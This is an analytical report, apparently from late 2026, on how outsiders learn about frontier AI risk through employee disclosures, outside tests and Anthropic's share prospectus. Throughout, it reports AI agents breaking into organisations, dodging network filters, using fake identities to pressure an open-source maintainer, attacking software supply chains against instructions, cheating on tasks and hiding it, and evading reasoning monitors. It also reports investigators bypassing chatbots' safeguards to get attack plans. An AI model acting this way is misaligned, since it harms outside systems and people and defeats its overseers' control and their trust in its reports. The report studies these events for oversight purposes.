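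The Medicare breach, by comparison, should have changed estimates of catastrophe risk very little. By 12 August, a careful outsider already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and that Claude had broken into three other organisations. If she put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and thought another minor breach was 1.2 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't, her estimate would rise to only about 1.2%. The 29-day delay mattered much more to Services Australia, which had a flaw to fix.

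The time before discovery is arguably stronger evidence of catastrophe risk than the breaches themselves, because agents trying to do great harm would need to go unnoticed for a while. Claude's attack in January went unnoticed for at least six months, although the model did not try to hide it. But each of Anthropic's four breaches involved agents working alone in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so they are weak evidence that a large group of agents could stay hidden for as long.

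Companies have since become faster at noticing incidents, at least in some runs. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around network filters to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shut-off failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

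## Security weaknesses and safety culture: what employees have revealed

Outsiders learned about most of the 2026 incidents from the companies or the victims. Current and former employees have been their main source on weak security and on how companies treat staff who complain about it. Some had fallen out with their employer, and many were bound by confidentiality agreements.

### The 2023 breach

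Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they also told the board. The public found out in July 2024, when two people anonymously described the breach to the New York Times (reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024).

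According to those two people, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives also thought national security was not at stake, since in their view the hacker was acting alone and not working for another country. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, so no outside investigator could check that belief.

The newspaper story appeared about 15 months after the staff meeting. That delay was roughly ten times as long as the one between OpenAI documenting the Medicare breach and the public hearing of it.

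The breach should not have raised anyone's estimate of catastrophe risk by much, because the hacker took ideas rather than model weights and the models of the time were much weaker than today's. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society. The executives' reasons for staying silent are more informative. They did not report the theft because they judged that it involved neither customer data nor foreign spies. An outsider who had known this in 2023 would have had reason to suspect that other thefts of research could go unreported too.

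### The security memo and the dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members. By his account, human resources gave him a formal warning for this and told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

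The Times reported that Aschenbrenner had alluded to the 2023 breach on the podcast, but he did not name the incident there. A correction to the transcript says only that an earlier link pointed to the wrong incident. He and the newspaper were probably describing the same event.

OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, as colleagues often did. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do anything the human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him, rather than giving him a warning, because of his earlier warning over the memo. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the concerns he had raised "did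 not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned that readers had only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not replied in more than a week. Documents could settle much of this dispute. OpenAI should have a copy of the formal warning and perhaps notes of the dismissal meeting, and a court could demand both.

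It is harder to say whether OpenAI's security was insufficient, because that depends on how dangerous one expects the stolen material to become. The breach gives Aschenbrenner some support, because if the executives were right that a private individual had read the company's research discussions, a foreign intelligence service could presumably have read at least as much.

### What outsiders can check about security now

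The theft of a leading model would be much more serious today because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra can break into widely used software, and a thief with the weights could run either one without the developer's filters. OpenAI's system card for Astra mentions encryption and restricted access. An OpenAI spokesperson said in October 2026 that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*.

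The outside assessments of 2025 and 2026 are little help in checking such claims. METR's exercise with four companies covered rogue agents, not human thieves. Wijk and colleagues could not examine the July attack in which agents took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. That attack may be the best public evidence of how OpenAI's internal defences cope with a capable intruder, but all the evidence about it comes from OpenAI. It is also an imperfect guide to theft, because the agents started inside the company's network and a thief would usually have to get in first.

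Security is one of the easier things for an outsider to verify if the company allows it. An auditor could place a dummy file beside the real weights, try to copy it out of the building, and report only whether the attempt succeeded. The result would be useful to regulators while revealing very little to thieves.

### The Right to Warn letter and the exit agreements

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he gave up equity worth nearly a million dollars rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked about twice as much by refusing to sign. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Kokotajlo and twelve others wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risk with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality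 agreements stopped them from speaking. The group added that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted staff to be free to criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to punish anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risk after other channels had failed.

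The letter describes no hidden danger, but its signatories could hardly have described one under the agreements they were complaining about, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current employees signed anonymously. They may have been wrong about what the company would do to them, but their fear still affected what the public could learn.

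In May 2024, shortly before the letter came out, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the non-disparagement terms in their exit agreements. The Decoder reported in June that the company also had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. However, chief executive Sam Altman sat on the committee, and a company hotline is weaker than a channel to regulators. OpenAI's September 2026 procedure for reporting incidents went further by giving staff a right of appeal.

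Disputes like Aschenbrenner's have continued nonetheless. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three dismissed employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Both could be true, since a worried employee may share documents she shouldn't, and a manager may enforce the rules more strictly against someone who complains. To find out whether OpenAI did this, an investigator would need to know how it treated people who broke the same rules without criticising it.

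### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they did not call for a pause.

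The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signatories on 28 July as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fewer than a quarter were anonymous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed, as had the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees take little risk by signing what their boss has signed, so the number of names is weaker evidence of hidden alarm than it looks. Companies might also welcome a slowdown that binds their competitors.

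Officials learned little from the statement. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had already suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the letter's momentum to a summer of striking advances, which outsiders could also follow.

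The 70 comments that signatories left are more useful, although most are opinions about public events. A few describe what the writers had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models did more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". Anthropic had said in April that AI assistance was not behind the sharp acceleration it saw with Mythos Preview, but in its August risk report it said that AI was making research significantly faster. Anyone who noticed Joseph's comment in July therefore had a few weeks' warning of the change.

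In another comment, an anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies is about whether AI will advance itself past human control in two years or in four. But people with similar access disagreed with one another in the same list. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, though he had seen it put pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the models' advanced hacking abilities and worried more about moderately capable models attacking poorly protected hospitals. Mowshowitz argues in his post on the letter that it shows "unmistakably" that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow. His claim about what they expect is well supported, but their terror is harder to establish from a statement that asks only for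 the option to slow down. The views of the employees who did not sign are unknown.

### The departures of 2026

Resignation letters usually mix what the writer saw at the company with news anyone could have read and the writer's predictions. Only what the writer saw can be private information. The table separates these observations from the rest for four people who left in 2026.

| Who left | Claims that draw on inside experience | Views that outsiders could form too |
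|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February | OpenAI's principles may already be eroding in favour of engagement | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead to manipulation of users |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February | It was difficult to make the organisation's principles guide its actions | "The world is in peril" |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September | Senior people express more fear in private than to the press | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
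| David Robinson, OpenAI, October | Changing the company's approach from inside was next to impossible | AI needs safeguards like those of nuclear power and aviation |

Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes the two February departures, which add little about catastrophe risk. Hitzig worried about advertising. Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research, so his doubt about the company's principles deserves some weight, but it is too general for an outsider to estimate risk from.

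Coxon had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years and had signed the July letter. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Giving up money suggests that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about the pressure to do so later, as the race intensified. His account of what he had seen is mildly reassuring evidence about Anthropic, and he had no financial reason to offer it.

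His most surprising claim was that executives tone down their fears for the press. If so, their official statements would understate how worried they are. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within days. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that current models were not an extinction threat, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of the risk from its current models as very low. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* wrongly attributes Hubinger's figure to Anthropic. A regulator who relied on that article would mistake one researcher's opinion for a company estimate, and Anthropic has not published one.

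Robinson was well placed to compare what OpenAI knew with what it published, because he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited as evidence the Hugging Face attack and the recent failure of an automatic shut-off. Both incidents were already public, but he added his judgement that incidents like these were "typical of the industry" because its people work so quickly and flexibly.

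OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The record partly supports both sides. OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But its summer pause in training came after the attack on Hugging Face, which is the order Robinson objects to. OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team in August and gave the work to other teams, according to CTech. That could bring safety work closer to the people building the models or leave nobody clearly responsible for it, and an outsider cannot tell which from the announcement.

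### Comparing insiders' estimates with outsiders'

A survey would have trouble measuring the information gap, because people choose whether to work at frontier developers partly based on what they already believe about AI. If employees put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and otherwise equally well-informed outsiders put it at 5%, the difference could reflect what the employees have seen at work or what they believed before they joined.

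Suppose a company hires 100 people whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe average 10%. Ten of them put it at 50% and later resign in protest. The average among the remaining 90 falls to about 5.6%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of current staff would now make the risk seem lower than the original group believed, and a survey of those who left would make it seem much higher. Recruitment can also skew the average in either direction. People who think AI is harmless may join for the pay, while people who think it very dangerous may join a safety team or refuse to work there at all.

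Current access to unreleased models explains little of the difference between individuals' published risk estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now at an organisation called Resolution, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI more capable than humans. That is well above the lower bound of 10% given by Hubinger, who still sees Anthropic's unreleased models. Irving did not limit his figure to the next decade, so the two are not strictly comparable.

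A better survey would ask the same people for their estimates before they joined and again a year later. It could also compare employees who had seen a particular restricted result with colleagues in similar jobs who had not. Even if people's estimates rose after they joined, that would not prove that they had seen new evidence. Coxon said colleagues at Anthropic routinely called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", and hearing that often may be enough to make people more worried.

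Financial Express notes that critics call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. This is largely true of a single probability for human extinction, but less true of the nearer-term predictions behind it. Coxon, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. Researchers could survey insiders and outsiders on several more precise predictions of this kind, such as whether a company will lose control of a group of agents for a week, and check which group is more accurate. If insiders consistently did better, their estimates of rarer events would deserve more trust too.

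### Why safety culture is hard to disclose

A company's safety culture shows in many small decisions. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test run continue on 27 June, and the company restarted its evaluations ten days later. Anthropic counted an employee's missing answer as a no. Each decision has an innocent explanation, and the records don't label any of them as a matter of culture.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's leaders told him that security was their first priority, but that something else came first whenever the company had to commit serious resources or accept a trade-off. A person who sat through ten such decisions could notice that security was passed over every time. That pattern would be harder to see in the company's notes, which would give a sensible reason for each decision. However, Aschenbrenner may have remembered the decisions that went against security better than those that favored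 it, and his colleagues may have known of drawbacks that he did not.

OpenAI publicly committed 20% of its computing power to long-term safety research, but according to Aschenbrenner it did not keep that commitment. A regulator who obtained the company's usage records could see how much computing power the safety team received, without needing to trust either side.

Most of what Robinson described has no such record. He could testify that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary, but OpenAI could respond with its framework, its 12 safety reports and its list of pauses, all of them genuine. An experienced safety engineer from the nuclear industry might agree with him after a month inside the company. Her conclusion would also be a judgement, but she would have no history with OpenAI and could apply the same standard to its competitors.

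Regulators could learn more by surveying a random sample of current employees than by waiting for unhappy ones to resign. They might ask whether a manager had overruled a request to delay a test or launch in the past three months, and compare the answers between companies. But employees who expect a refusal eventually stop asking, so those at the company with the worst culture might report no overruled requests.

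## What outside testers found for themselves

A regulator who cannot check what employees say about a model may be able to test the model instead. Anyone with access and enough skill can see how well it hacks and whether it stays within its instructions. If such tests showed everything that matters, governments could require access to the models and would have little need for developers' records or opinions. In 2026 several outsiders tested leading models with little or no inside information, and in one case they found worse behaviour than the developer's own tests had suggested.

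### Attacks on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

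AISI later tested models on a better-protected network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. On 1 December AISI announced that two models had broken it.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
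| Weakly defended | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Weakly defended | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Weakly defended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off in the Zero Energy tests. AISI did not say whether any of Anthropic's were off in the earlier test of Mythos Preview. Neither network had security staff who could respond to an attack. A set-up error gave the models more access to Zero Energy than AISI intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National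 Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its published results show.

The developers already knew the gist of both results. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability before AISI published, and OpenAI had classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months before the Zero Energy announcement. AISI gave outsiders a reason to believe claims they might have dismissed as marketing, but it did not reveal a danger the companies had missed or hidden. It is unclear whether either company saw AISI's particular results before the public did.

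The three months are a rough guide to how long an outsider can take to confirm a developer's conclusion. Secrecy need not explain much of the delay, because tests hard enough to challenge the best models take months to build and are slow to run. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but the model had been publicly available for two weeks when the findings came out.

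The results for Mythos Preview also depended on which version AISI received. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the first simulated network, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, though with so few attempts that difference could be luck. The newer version also completed a second network, where the earlier one had got stuck, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A tester who honestly reports results from an early version may therefore understate what the company's model can do by the time they are published.

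### The actions AISI discovered in July

In July, AISI discovered behavior in Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that their developers apparently did not know about. It had given seven models the same hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to block hacking, were off.

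Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI discovered the incident involving the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions on 28 July and published on 4 August. OpenAI says that AISI told it about the actions on 3 August, six days after AISI discovered them. Anthropic had more warning because, in its own tests, it had identified Mythos 5's attack on real systems by 24 July. But AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people in this way without specific prompting.

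One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. AISI published this three weeks before OpenAI's technical report described agents using an internal message board. AISI observed very similar behaviour without seeing any of OpenAI's files, which is good evidence that testing can replace company records.

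This is more surprising because AISI did only 122 runs. In Anthropic's first review of its own records, models had breached real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. At that rate, 122 runs would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one breach. AISI saw far more misbehaviour, partly because it counted failed attempts. But a few runs under the right conditions can also reveal more than a very large number of ordinary ones, and AISI's conditions encouraged misbehaviour. The task was hard, the internet was open, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

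AISI also made some of the same mistakes as the developers. The agents' activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed for three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the activity was caught by general security monitoring. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. Outside testers can have unexamined records too, since AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

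### A result that contradicted OpenAI's

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence that outsiders can correct what a developer believes about its own model. AISI built a simulation in which an agent could carry out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people then install. The simulation involved no live systems, and the cyber classifiers were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

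OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, Astra received less than half as many serious flags as Sol, whereas in AISI's simulation it completed attacks about 4.6 times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because most of the employees' tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that even in OpenAI's replay, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

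A careful outsider who had read only OpenAI's overall conclusion should have become more worried after seeing AISI's figures. The size of that change should depend on whether Astra believed the simulation was real. AISI calls uncertainty about this the main limitation of its results, and says only that it is "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI knew of the finding by the time it released Astra on 3 September, because AISI had tested the model beforehand. The public could also read about it that month, before AISI published its own post on 28 September. OpenAI therefore knew only shortly before the public did, and it had learned of the finding from an outsider.

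### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside testers with access to a model cannot always determine what it can do. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust.

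The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers more than 18 months of progress, or six times the three-month lead a developer might typically have over outsiders. For this measure, uncertainty about how to interpret the test mattered far more than early access to the model.

OpenAI may have had a better estimate, but nothing public shows that it did. Its records could show how often the model cheats in other settings, but METR would still have to decide whether to count a task completed by a forbidden shortcut as a success, which depends on what the measurement is for. Someone worried about a model that breaks rules to reach a goal might reasonably count it, but an employer who wants dependable work would not.

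The scoring problem may be worse than it appears from the three figures, because testers have to notice cheating before they can score it. Every model that AISI examined for this behaviour tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. If METR missed some of Sol's cheating, even its strictest score could be too high.

### Covert tests of public chatbots

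In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The normal safeguards were on, but GAO's investigators got around them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots tested gave information that could help someone plan an attack. Two did so for a mass-casualty bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

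That comparison with weeks or months is weaker than the rest of the findings. Anthropic questioned whether AI had offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches, and GAO replied that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO's investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO agreed that it had run too few tests to draw statistical conclusions or compare the chatbots.

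A single bombing would also do far less harm than the catastrophes a risk-priced fee is meant to cover. The tests are relevant because they show that the safeguards of four widely used products can fail, and similar safeguards are supposed to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Both the companies and the public already knew about that general weakness. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

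It is less certain whether the companies noticed these particular conversations. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

GAO's findings were independent, but they reached the public about five months or more after the tests. By then, the versions it had used were no longer the companies' best. *A Weak First Lock* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI said it had taken the requests behind 325 of the responses, rerun them on GPT-6 Astra, and generally got more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this, so readers still depend on the company for evidence about the newer model. GAO also withheld which chatbot had produced which plan, to stop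 others from copying the tests. As a result, a regulator cannot use the public version to decide which developer most needs to improve.

### What testers still depended on

GAO didn't need the companies' cooperation only because it tested products that anyone could use. AISI needed OpenAI to give it access to Astra before release, and no outsider can test a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. AISI also needed the cyber classifiers turned off to measure the model without the filters. It says it can disable them because it is a "trusted testing partner", a status that a developer could presumably withdraw.

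Testers also learn a lot from a model's written reasoning. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Someone who saw only its actions might have concluded that it had misunderstood. In METR's review of four companies, the developers chose to supply this reasoning. Written reasoning may become less useful to everyone, because OpenAI found that Astra-class models, when testers told them to, could evade monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI now says that auditors need techniques beyond reading it.

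Outside testers' findings do little for the public if the testers cannot publish them. In summer 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before release, and the chatbot explained to him how to plan a massacre. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported this in April, at least eight months later. AISI, by contrast, published its July findings within a week and named both developers. METR needed the four companies' approval before publishing their non-public information.

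Even with all of this, a tester learns about the model but little about the company. Running Astra does not reveal how many employees can copy its weights, whether anyone reads the alerts about it, or what its training rewarded. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers without help from OpenAI, but it could not have known that OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the message board in May.

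Testers also have to guess what to look for. AISI says that knowing about earlier incidents helped it assess Astra, and that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown remains an "urgent and open technical question". Such failures often appear first in a developer's records, because its agents do much more work than a tester's. When AISI saw agents leaving messages for one another in late July, OpenAI's logs had contained such messages for about ten weeks.

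## Anthropic's share prospectus: what a company says when omissions carry liability

American securities law can make a company write down what it thinks could go wrong, which outside testers who examine its models cannot do. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a document that describes the material risks to investors. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the document misstates a material fact or omits one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake of fact, and the directors and executives who sign the document may be liable too.

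Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, and it published the prospectus on 26 October. According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. In September, the website The State of AI had said that the filing would be a useful test. It said existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it helped the company stand out from its competitors, but that a false or careless statement about it in a prospectus could cost money.

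### The warnings and what was already public

Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built and ran it without enough safeguards. It considered the danger greatest if people misused or weaponised the technology or gave it a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this concern within the company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes several of the more specific warnings.

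| Subject | Warning in the prospectus | Already public |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against instructions | Models may resist shutdown, try blackmail or get into other people's systems | System cards and Anthropic's reports on its breaches |
| Concealment | Models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so tests of alignment may get worse | Rare cases of hidden misbehaviour in the Mythos Preview system card |
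| Building successors | Flaws may pass into later models and be hard to find | The August risk report on AI's role in research |
| Theft | States, insiders or applicants with false identities may steal company secrets | Plans in the Responsible Scaling Policy to look for intruders and insiders |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophe | Apparently nothing from Anthropic |

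Most of this summarizes what a careful outsider had already read. The prospectus also mentions the recent cybersecurity incidents and a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. Both were already public, and press accounts of the prospectus describe no incident that Anthropic had previously kept private.

The warning about theft shows how little such a list can reveal. Almost any technology company could say that a foreign state or a disloyal employee might steal its secrets. An insurer would want to know how often testers hired to break in had managed to copy a model's weights, which a list of possible thieves does not show. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a similar warning that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee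 that it will identify every capability it ought to restrict. Investors therefore know that Anthropic makes these calls, but not how close any of them was.

The insurance warning is more useful. Trout found insurers reluctant to cover AI catastrophes, and Anthropic has now told its investors that insurers might be unable to cover the worst case at any price. That supports the argument for some kind of government scheme, though it doesn't show how likely the worst case is.

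Outsiders can learn more about whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model from the prospectus's financial pages than from its paragraph on existential risk. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of Anthropic's latest quarter. Fixed bills this large give the company a strong reason to keep releasing models. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion, so it could probably afford a pause of some months.

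### How one paragraph changed in 15 days

The most important new information came in two amendments. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it added that this had already happened, and so admitted to investors that its own monitoring had been late. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility, which may be why Anthropic made the change.

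In the same amendment, Anthropic warned that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

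The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest sustained pace it achieved without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra staff or chips alone would not count. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

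Because the policy allows for expectations, Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without claiming that any existing model had. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is consistent with the next day's amendment, but someone who read only the system card would have formed a very different impression of where the company thought it stood.

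Zinner searched Anthropic's newsroom and policy page for a separate announcement and found none, so the public seems to have first learned of the decision from the prospectus. But the underlying information had reached outsiders slightly earlier. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR, but she had not taken part in its study of Anthropic or seen the unredacted version. She based her conclusion on METR's public report and Anthropic's policy.

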